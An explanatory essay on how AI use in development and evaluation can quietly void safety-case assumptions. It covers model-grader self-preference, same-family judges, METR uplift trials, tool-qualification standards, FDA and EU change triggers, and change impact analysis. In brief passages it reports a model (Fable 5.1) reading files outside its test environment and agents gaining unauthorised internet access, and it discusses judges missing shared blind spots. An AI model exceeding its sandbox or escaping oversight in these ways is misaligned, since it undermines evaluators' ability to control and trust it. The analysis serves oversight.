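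Using an older model to look for loopholes assumes that it can find whatever the new model will find, which becomes less likely as models improve. Anthropic reports that weaker models find more of the loopholes when they have much more computing time and more specific instructions. Anthropic's report is about training environments, but an evaluator who uses an older model to check a test for loopholes makes the same assumption.

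The other job was reviewing the alignment assessment. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions. Mythos 5's review found the draft accurate but listed several omissions. For instance, the draft reported one incident but covered two other observations only in aggregate, although staff had grouped all three together. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two observations, and that it considered them less concerning.

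Readers therefore learned something that was missing from the draft. But Mythos 5 was hardly an independent reviewer, since it had also produced many of the draft's scores.

### Why evaluators use model graders

A model grader is an AI model that scores another model's work against written criteria. Evaluators use one for questions that a fixed rule can't settle, such as whether an answer was misleading. In the behavioural audit for the September card, an investigator model set up each scenario and played the user. A judge model then scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen qualities, including deception and recklessness. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as both judge and investigator, and also used a variant without its safeguards as an investigator.

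The audit ran about 4,100 sessions for each tested model. If a person took half an hour to read and score each session, scoring one model would take 2,050 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Half an hour is probably too little, because a session can contain dozens of conversations. Without model graders, evaluators would have to run far fewer scenarios and be more likely to miss rare behaviour.

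A single judge also applies the same criteria to every model. If it scores them all half a point too high, the differences between them stay the same, which matters because Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. But the differences do change if the judge is too lenient only with models related to it.

### How large is self-preference?

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to give higher marks to its own work or to work by similar models. Anthropic measures it by showing a grader the same transcripts of unacceptable behaviour under two labels, one saying that Claude wrote them and the other that another company's model did. Any difference in the average scores must therefore come from the label.

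Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points more lenient on a 10-point scale when told the author was Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. According to *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, the bias was under 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It was larger for Haiku 4.5, which is older and smaller, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

A bias of 0.1 points is unlikely to change a conclusion unless two models are almost tied. The relevant bias is the grader's, not the tested model's. Mythos 5 judged the September audit and, according to Anthropic, had shown no clear bias. The result for Mythos 5.1 matters more for future audits that it judges.

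However, the test detects only the effect of the label. Suppose a transcript deserves 8 out of 10 for deception, and the judge gives it 3 whichever company the label names. The measured self-preference is zero, but the score is wrong by five points. The judge might also recognise Claude's style in a transcript labelled as another company's work, which would make the measured bias too small.

### Judges from the same family

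A more serious objection, given the evidence on correlated errors, is that a judge from the tested model's family may share its blind spots. If both models classify emailing a customer without permission as helpful initiative, the audit will record it as good behaviour.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of its audit, such as unrealistic scenarios, very long tasks and languages other than English. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, but it should also include the use of a judge from the same model family as the audited model. Most of the listed items concern situations that the audit rarely creates or simulates poorly. If the judge and the audited model shared a blind spot, the judge could miss misbehavior even when the scenario was realistic and the misbehavior was fully visible to it.

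Earlier models also grade later ones. According to another unofficial summary, also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 was a grader and transcript reviewer in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, and one of several judges of its mathematical proofs. Mythos 5 later judged Mythos 5.1. Each evaluation therefore depends on an earlier evaluation having been right about the judge. Opus 4.6 had also helped to repair the software used in its own evaluation. A mistaken standard could in principle pass from one generation to the next, although there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

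People can do some of the checking instead of AI. For the September card, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts. External testing also helps. One partner discovered that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment. But that partner's environment happened to contain a gap that made this possible, so the discovery supports varying the environments more than it supports varying the judges.

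The most direct check on a judge is to have people grade a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing its scores. The resulting agreement rate can be misleading when misbehaviour is rare. In an invented example, people find misbehaviour in 20 of 1,000 transcripts:

| Judge | Bad transcripts caught | Good transcripts wrongly flagged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% |
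| Catches most misbehaviour | 15 of 20 | 25 of 980 | 97% |

The useless judge has the higher agreement rate, so an evaluator should report how many of the bad transcripts the judge caught. The evaluator should also take extra examples from the transcripts most likely to be bad, since a random sample may contain very few bad ones. The check also assumes the people did the grading themselves.

### Developers who don't want to work without AI

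METR's trials of programming speed show that it has become hard to find people who will work without AI. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

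| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates for the second trial suggest that AI now saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the change, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they proposed. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided proposing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

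In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer proposes.

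METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers. That is likely, but it depends on developers having some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, and METR's earlier work found that developers' estimates of their own speedup were unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, so some developers may have refused as much because of the lower pay as because of AI.

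Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers who run several AI agents at once often work on something else while they wait, so it is unclear how many hours to assign to each task. Counting the waiting time makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the time spent giving instructions may make it look faster. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is.

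If people lost practice at working without AI, AI would look better by comparison, as may have happened in some colonoscopy trials. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR (2026), in a separate progress report, calls this trial method unreliable. It is considering several alternatives:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to take part and follow the rules.
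- Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to leave out, though the tasks might not resemble their normal work.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but METR expects it to make the selection of developers worse. It would also make a real effect harder to detect.

METR also plans to use surveys, records of everyday work and direct tests of AI agents. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack a randomized comparison, so it is harder to tell how long the same work would have taken without AI.

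### People who use AI without the evaluator knowing

The developers in METR's trial told METR that they preferred to work with AI. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, have less reason to disclose that they use AI if they earn a fixed fee and the rules forbid it. Their AI use can bias an evaluation in either direction, depending on what the researchers want to measure.

Suppose people working alone get 60% of questions right and a model gets 80%. If a third of the workers secretly copy the model's answers, the measured human score rises to about 67% and the model's lead falls from 20 points to 13, so the model seems less capable relative to people than it is. Suppose researchers then use the same workers to check a model grader that agrees with real human judgements 80% of the time. If a third of the workers copy the grader's verdicts, measured agreement rises to about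 87%, so the grader seems more reliable than it is.

In a survey, answers copied from a model would shift the results towards the model's usual answers. The direction of the shift would depend on the question, and the answers would probably vary less than people's real opinions do.

Participants may also receive AI help without looking for it. An uplift trial tests how much a model helps people with a task, such as dangerous biology work, by comparing them with a control group that has only ordinary resources. If those resources include web search, the control group may now see an AI-written answer at the top of the results. The control group then does better, and the measured uplift falls.

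The control group should have today's AI-assisted search if a company wants to know what its new model adds to the tools people already have, but not if it wants to know how much AI in total has increased the danger. Suppose three successive models let 30%, 45% and 60% of novices complete a dangerous task, while the AI-assisted search available at the time of each trial lets 20%, 35% and 50% do so. Each trial would measure an uplift of ten percentage points, even though the share of novices who succeed is twice as high with the third model as with the first.

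A capability threshold defined by people's work can move in a similar way. The Opus 4.6 card includes a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had reached most of the relevant test thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. If entry-level researchers take on more ambitious work because AI helps them, a model will have to do more to replace them. Models could then take longer to reach the threshold than Anthropic intended.

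Evaluators can avoid control groups by asking people what they could have done without AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes such an exercise from Anthropic's November system card. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

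These figures are guesses about a situation nobody observed, and participants who now rely on AI might overestimate how long the work would take by hand. It is also unclear whether the guesses assume that participants would still have had an older model. The work itself was weak on feasibility, since no report has scored above 3 out of 10. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the next biological threshold, but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

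### How a contaminated control group hides an effect

In a final invented case, a company tests whether its model helps novices complete a laboratory procedure. It gives the model to 50 people and allows another 50 to use only web search. Without AI, 20% of novices would succeed, and with the model 50% do, so the true effect is 30 percentage points. But 20 people in the control group read AI answers in their search results, and those answers help them as much as the model would have.

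| | Control group without AI | Control group with 20 AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the model | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Successes in the control group | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Measured effect | 30 points | 18 points |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 12 to 48 points | −1 to 37 points |

When AI helps a share *c* of the control group as much as it helps the people with the model:

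measured effect = true effect × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is 0.4, so the trial finds 60% of the true effect. Its confidence interval now includes zero, and the company could report that it found no significant evidence that the model helps. That would be a dangerous error. If the infusion pump manufacturer made the same mistake when testing an AI assistant for its reviewers, it would only undervalue a useful tool.

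A company that knows *c* could divide the measured effect by 1 − *c*, which gives 18 ÷ 0.6, or 30 points. This works only if the AI answers were as helpful as the model. If they were half as helpful, 13 people in the control group would succeed, the measured effect would be 24 points, and the correction would give 40 points instead of 30.

Leaving out the 20 AI users can be just as misleading, because they may differ from the rest. If they were more resourceful, for example, 35% of them might have succeeded without AI, compared with 10% of the other 30. Removing them would lower the control group's success rate to 10% and raise the measured effect to 40 points. It is safer to give the control group a search tool without AI answers from the start, and to log what participants use so the company can check whether the restriction worked.

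## Which changes do existing rules send back for review?

Regulators can't re-examine a product every time something about it changes, so change control rules list the events that reopen an approval. Every other change goes ahead on the old evidence. The lists mostly cover changes to the product, such as a new design or a new use. AI can make an assumption false without any of these events, and then nobody has a duty to check. For example, a company that lets an AI model repair its tests has changed how it produces its evidence, but it may not have to tell anyone.

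### Tools that write or check software

Safety standards have rules about software tools because a faulty tool can put an error into a product or hide one. Broadly, a developer must either verify what a tool produces or qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it works as required.

| Standard | Main use | When the tool itself needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | Aircraft | It replaces, reduces or automates a required step, and nobody verifies its output |
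| ISO 26262, part 8 | Road vehicles | It could introduce or miss an error, and the company isn't highly confident of catching that error |
| IEC 61508, part 3 | Industrial control and much else | It helps to produce the running code (tools that only test or check need an assessment of how they might fail) |

The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, recognises both aircraft documents. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, how strictly a developer must qualify a tool depends on the software's importance and on what a tool error could do. For the most critical aircraft software, a tool that writes code needs the strictest of five levels because it could insert an error. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, says the testing at that level approaches the rigour required for the most critical software itself. A tool that only automates a check usually needs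 the least strict level because at worst it misses an error.

Qualifying an AI coding assistant would be difficult because no document defines the right response to a vague request for code. Vendors also replace their models often, and IEC 61508 requires developers to qualify each new version of a tool. Developers can reuse older evidence only if the new version is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults, which is hard to argue for a retrained model.

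Most developers will therefore try to verify the output instead. They can treat the assistant like a new programmer, whose code also goes through review and testing. This approach is reasonable and doesn't depend on the assistant being reliable, but the review has to work. At the company where AI doubled developers' output, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell. Adopting an assistant doesn't change the review requirement, so nothing prompts the developer to check whether reviewers can still meet it.

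Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, says the quick answer to whether code developed by a language model can satisfy these standards is "no". IEC 61508 has over 50 documentation requirements for code, and as far as he knows, none of the standards makes any provision for code from language models. He is right that a model's own assurance that it has met the requirements would be worthless. But the lack of a special provision isn't a ban. If people write the documents and verify the code in full, the ordinary rule for unqualified tools seems to cover it. Ladkin also mentions ISO/IEC 22440, a document in preparation, but it deals with neural networks inside critical systems, not AI that writes ordinary code.

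The verification route becomes much weaker when AI also does the verifying. An AI reviewer is a checking tool, so under DO-178C the developer must qualify it unless people review its output. But people would have to read the code themselves to find what the AI missed, so using it would save little work. If the developer qualifies the reviewer, the least strict qualification level may apply. That level makes sense for a tool whose misses are unrelated to the author's errors, but an AI reviewer's misses may be related to them.

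ISO 26262 handles this somewhat better, because its classification explicitly depends on how confident the company is of catching a tool's errors. Suppose a car maker decided that its coding assistant needed no qualification because engineers read every line. If an AI reviewer takes over the reading, that reason no longer holds, and the company should classify the assistant again. But someone has to notice that the new reviewer affects the earlier decision, and the two changes may happen in different departments a year apart.

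Procedures can also stay in use after the tools they were written for have been replaced. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart of the FAA circular, allows companies with established processes under the previous edition, DO-178B from 1992, to keep using them on new projects if they meet certain criteria. This includes their processes for qualifying tools.

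### Changes to a medical device in the United States

A manufacturer normally brings a device like the infusion pump to the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulation, which Innolitics reprints, requires a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this to software. According to RegDesk's summary, one of its questions is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use. The manufacturer answers the questions itself and keeps its reasoning on file if it decides no submission is necessary.

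Suppose the pump manufacturer starts using AI to write and review its dose-limit code. The manufacturer would probably file nothing, because the pump does the same things as before. The regulation gives a new manufacturing process as an example of a significant change, but to file on that basis, the manufacturer would have to consider the coding assistant part of such a process and judge that the assistant could significantly affect safety.

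The FDA's quality system rule is more likely to prompt a review. Since February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate the software in their quality systems before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. An AI reviewer that signs off on safety-related code arguably counts as such software. The manufacturer's own quality staff would do the review, and the FDA might see it only during an inspection.

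For products that contain AI, the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the manufacturer's intended changes, how it will develop, validate and release them, and their expected effect. The FDA reviews the plan with the original submission, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still need a new submission.

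In a hypothetical example, the maker of a sepsis model plans to retrain it every year on recent records and release the new version only if its calibration slope is between 0.9 and 1.1. This is better than freezing the model or sending every version to the FDA, because the plan requires the maker to measure calibration on current patients. But the plan governs only what the maker does. If a hospital buys an AI scribe that changes the sepsis model's inputs, nobody has modified the device, so neither the plan nor the 510(k) rule applies.

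If a hospital built its own model, there may be no approval to reopen. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

Regulators are working on more rules. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. International regulators have also published guidance on change control plans for software. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined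 Change Control Plans* describes it as an attempt to harmonise national rules.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. High-risk systems include many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants, and providers must use the assessment to show that these systems meet the Act's requirements. A change counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128 of the Act, the modified system counts as a new one, but changes that result from a system learning in use are exempt if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

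*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses a hypothetical hospital to show how a rule about single systems can miss a problem. One AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates, and uses the first system's risk class to set the sensitivity of its alerts. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows. This improves accuracy for elderly patients and probably isn't a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the unchanged ward system may receive inputs outside the range of its validation and become less accurate.

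A provider can also influence how often it will need a new assessment. Schnurr observes that later changes are judged against the original assessment, so a provider has a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. Broad plans are legitimate, but they make more depend on the first review, when the assessors know least about how the system will behave in use.

Under the Act, a company or hospital that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. For example, if a manufacturer sells a model as an aid to human readers and a breast screening service uses it to replace one of them, the service has arguably changed the model's intended purpose. If the manufacturer sells it as an independent reader, the service is using it as intended, and the Act doesn't require a new assessment of what happens at arbitration. It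 would help in such cases if official guidance listed organisational changes, including new arrangements for human oversight, among the changes that may affect compliance, as Schnurr suggests.

None of this has much practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing confirms that the 2028 date still applies to medical devices. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and Schnurr notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, defines substantial modification similarly. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

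The Omnibus also keeps a separate trigger for older systems. Those already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A private hospital could therefore buy a risk model in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply, though medical device rules still would. This gives providers a reason to leave old models unchanged, but that is not necessarily the cautious choice, because Kopanitsa's four unchanged hospital systems all became less well calibrated.

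Two duties in the Act may partly cover the AI scribe. A hospital that controls a high-risk system's input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The provider's monitoring must also consider interactions with other AI systems where relevant. These duties give the hospital and the provider a reason to examine the scribe, but they don't reopen the approval.

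### What makes an AI laboratory evaluate a model again?

AI laboratories write many of their own triggers for review. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with gains in efficiency. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Numerical triggers like these are easy to apply, but letting an existing model edit a company's evaluation software wouldn't set off either one.

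The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has broader triggers. It covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. New tools or permissions can therefore trigger a review, but only if staff judge the change to be significant.

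The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring review when assumptions lapse. Signatories must update their report on a model with systemic risk when they have reason to think their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. The code's examples include giving the model more tools, changing how it fits into other systems, and developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations. Schnurr explains that the AI Act relieves companies of some duties for models they use only internally, but not for models with systemic risk.

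These triggers depend on someone recognising the event. The Anthropic staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation software were fixing one problem at a time, and an engineer could easily see each fix as maintenance. OpenAI's agents gained internet access by accident, so there was no decision to review. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires laboratories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks. Having named people in these roles is an improvement if engineers know which changes to report to them.

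### Four changes under the current rules

The table applies these rules to four changes. It includes the EU's high-risk duties, which for medical devices begin in August 2028.

| Change | Who must review what | What can go unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adopts a coding assistant | The developer must qualify the tool or verify its output. A medical device maker may also have to validate it as quality system software. | Whether reviewers can keep up, and whether an AI reviewer shares the assistant's errors |
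| A hospital adds an AI scribe beside an approved risk model | In the EU, the hospital must check that the input data it controls suit the model. The model's maker need not seek a new approval. | In the US, the effect of the new notes on the model's calibration |
| A screening service replaces a reader | A regulator or approved assessor reviews the AI product for its stated purpose. In the EU, the service may need a new assessment if it uses the product for another purpose. | How arbitrators treat the AI's flags, and whether the remaining readers keep their skills |
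| A laboratory lets a model edit its test code | A laboratory that has signed the EU code must update its report if the change materially undermines its evaluations. | Small repairs that nobody recognises as a change to the evidence |

A careful organisation may examine the matters in the last column even though the product and tool rules discussed here do not clearly require it. For example, a national screening programme can demand evidence about its whole pathway before it replaces any readers.

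### Would broader triggers flood the reviewers?

Regulators could require a review whenever someone introduces AI into the work around an approved product. The main objection is that reviewers would receive far more cases than they could examine properly. US device makers made a similar argument in 2011, when the FDA issued broader guidance on which changes need a new 510(k). They claimed that the number of submissions would grow exponentially, but Congress withdrew the guidance in 2012 (Sidley, 2017), so the claim was never tested.

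Reviewing changes takes a lot of time. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, interviewed 14 engineers at one maker of industrial control systems, where developers must analyse the effects of each change before making it. The engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on this. If AI doubled the number of changes and each still needed its own analysis, that would become 100 to 200 hours. The engineers mentioned motivation more often than any other difficulty, and one developer qualified an estimate of how long a form takes with "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste". A heavier load would presumably lead to more copying.

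A broader trigger for review could catch fewer problems. In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of which break an important assumption, and its reviewers have 500 hours to check them. They find 90% of the broken assumptions in the changes they review if they spend ten hours on each change, but only 20% if they spend half an hour.

| Trigger | Changes reviewed | Broken assumptions among them | Time per change | Expected number found |
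|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 5 | 10 hours | 4.5 |
| Every change | 1,000 | 20 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| Six-minute screening, then review | 40 | 12 | 10 hours | 10.8 |

The flooding argument is therefore a sound objection to reviewing everything in equal depth, but it doesn't justify the narrow trigger. In the third row, screening takes 100 hours and leaves 400 for the 40 changes that look most serious. The result depends on the screening picking out 12 of the 20. Asking whether the product has changed would miss an AI scribe or an AI code reviewer, so the company could instead ask whether the change affects who writes, checks or records anything the safety case relies on.

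Reopening an approval also doesn't have to mean repeating every test. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to retest aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. He warns that defining substantial modification too broadly would discourage providers from improving their systems. (The series that includes his paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, but the concern is reasonable.) As a possible safeguard, he suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. This check would detect a change like the hospital's new scribe only if it also covered changes in the model's surroundings.

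## How can one trace which assumptions a change has broken?

When a company reviews a change, it has to work out which parts of its safety case the change affects. Engineers call this change impact analysis. Software can do some of it if someone has recorded how the system and the safety argument are connected. People have to find any unrecorded connections by asking how the work used to be done.

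### Following the recorded links

GSN-IA is an algorithm for tracing how a system change affects an argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021) sets it out in full. The algorithm takes models of the old and new systems, the argument, the recorded links between the system and the argument, and a list of the parts that engineers added, deleted or modified. It labels each element of the argument "reuse" if the change does not affect it, "recheck" if someone must confirm it is still true, or "revise" if its wording may be wrong, for instance because it mentions a part that no longer exists.

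The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start from the deleted and modified parts of the old system and follow the dependencies to related parts. Do the same in the new system from the added and modified parts.
2. Follow the recorded links from all these parts to the argument, and mark the elements at the other end "recheck".
3. Mark "revise" every element linked to a deleted part.
4. Mark the immediate neighbours of the "revise" elements "recheck". Then follow the dependencies inside the argument from every "recheck" element as far as they go, and mark those elements "recheck" too.
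5. Mark everything else "reuse".

Shahin and colleagues apply the algorithm to a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane. If engineers modify the visual warning, the algorithm marks two claims and three pieces of evidence for rechecking. If they modify the general alarm component instead, it marks three claims and four pieces of evidence. The alarm has no direct link to the argument, so the algorithm finds these items through the visual and audio warnings, which are linked to it.

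Jaradat and Graydon propose a simpler method that works on the evidence alone. Each piece of evidence gets a manifest listing the documents and components it came from and the version of each. If a manifest lists version 1.0 of a design and the current version is 1.1, a program flags the evidence as out of date. In their example, engineers simplify the software that monitors a truck's fuel level, and the program flags an analysis based on the old design. With enough manifests, the program could also trace indirect inputs, such as a life test that feeds a failure analysis that feeds a fault tree. They had not implemented or tested the method when they described it.

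*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites a study which found that engineers in practice handle the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no recorded links at all. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It adds that reviewers who have to extract the argument from such a long document may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

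### Where the links run out

Suppose the infusion pump manufacturer has perfect records and runs GSN-IA after its engineers start using a coding assistant. The system model describes the pump, which has not changed, so the list of changes is empty. The algorithm therefore labels the whole argument "reuse", which is correct for the inputs it received.

Proving the algorithm correct would not reveal missing links. Shahin and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that their version for whole product families gives the same results as running the original on each product, but the proof takes the recorded links as given. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that check the structure of arguments. It concludes that a property the format never declares is "checked by nothing at all".

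The manufacturer can extend the model to include the people and tools that produce the evidence. The author, reviewer and tester become parts of the system, linked to the review records and the test report. Adopting the assistant then modifies three parts and adds one, and the algorithm marks the records for rechecking. Manifests can serve the same purpose if the manifest attached to a review record identifies the person or tool that read the code.

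That fix has two weaknesses. First, a name in a manifest may stay the same while what it refers to changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the owner can't assume that the configuration it assessed is still the one in use. Second, marking an item "recheck" only shows an engineer where to look. The engineer can follow the procedure, find a valid signature on a review record and close the file without noticing the problem.

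### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

One approach is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that the people who judge a safety case are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. In Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, engineers build a positive argument and then search for defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, engineers start by listing reasons a claim could be false and then try to eliminate them. Any doubt they can't eliminate stays in the case as a residual risk.

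Doubts that were ruled out are a good place to look for lapsed assumptions, because each was ruled out for a reason. For example, an engineer may have asked whether the pump's author and reviewer could misread the same unit, and a colleague may have dismissed the doubt because the two had trained at different companies. That reason no longer holds once both use the same AI assistant. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the rationale and underlying assumption for every defeater, especially a dismissed one, so that later reviewers can audit the reasoning. A manufacturer that kept such records could search them for every dismissal that relied on a fact about a person.

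Most companies will have to start without those records. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their draft arguments. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the team that wrote the case, then by others in the organisation, and finally by outsiders. They compare this to a court, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out.

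Guide words give the search more structure. Chemical engineers introduced them to find hazards in plants, by applying a fixed list of words to each step of a process. Applied to the step "a second engineer reads every change", they raise questions like these:

| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The engineer signs without reading |
| Less | The engineer reads only the assistant's summary |
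| More | Ten times as many changes arrive |
| Late | The engineer reads the code after its release |
| Other than | A model reads the code instead |

In STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed, analysts diagram who controls what and what information they act on. They then consider how each action could be unsafe if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too short a time. For the pump, the nurse's action is starting the infusion. In the old diagram, the dose comes from a prescription and the pump compares it with a limit. The new diagram adds an arrow from the pump to the nurse for a suggested dose. The analyst can then ask whether the suggestion and the limit come from the same source, a question that didn't arise for the old pump.

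Both methods examine a description of a workflow, and descriptions tend to omit what people do without being told. It therefore helps to ask what was true of each role only because a person filled it. Graydon and Lehman (2025) point out in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that an engineer writing a safety argument may notice evidence against it. No job description mentions this, and the company may lose this check if a language model writes the argument. They add that supervising a model's work is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise such work.

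Asking the same question reveals several assumptions about the pump's engineers. An engineer who isn't sure whether a limit is in milligrams or micrograms can ask a pharmacist, whereas an AI assistant may pick one without asking. A human reviewer with sixty changes to read in a day will probably complain, and the manager then learns that reviews are no longer thorough. The manager gets no such warning when a model reviews the changes.

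### The pump argument, traced in full

Suppose the author, reviewer and tester of the dose-limit code all start using the same coding assistant, and the manufacturer adds a pump feature that suggests a dose to the nurse. GSN-IA would probably catch the new feature, because it is a new part of the product and the display it appears on is linked to the claim about the nurse. It would catch the shared coding assistant only if the model included the engineers and their tools.

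The table gives the four original assumptions and then four that nobody had written down.

| Assumption | How it was secured | Does it still hold? | Evidence now void | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and reviewer err independently | Two engineers with different backgrounds | No, the same assistant helps both | Review records since the switch, as proof of a separate check | A reviewer who works without the assistant, or a measured coincident-failure ratio |
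| The reviewer has time to read every change | Few changes a day | Unknown until someone counts them | Records from days with more changes than anyone could read | A daily limit on changes |
| The tests were not fitted to the code | The tester worked from the requirements | No, if the assistant sees the code | Test reports since the switch | Expected results that a person writes from the requirements |
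| The nurse can judge a dose unaided | Ward procedure and training | Doubtful, because the nurse sees a suggestion first | Training records from the old pump | A trial with some wrong suggestions, on simulated patients |
| The dose comes from outside the pump | The old pump could not suggest one | No | The claim that the dose limit is a separate check on the dose | A separately maintained source for the suggestions |
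| Someone asks when a requirement is unclear | The engineers' habits | Unknown | None, since nobody recorded it | A pharmacist who confirms every unit and limit |
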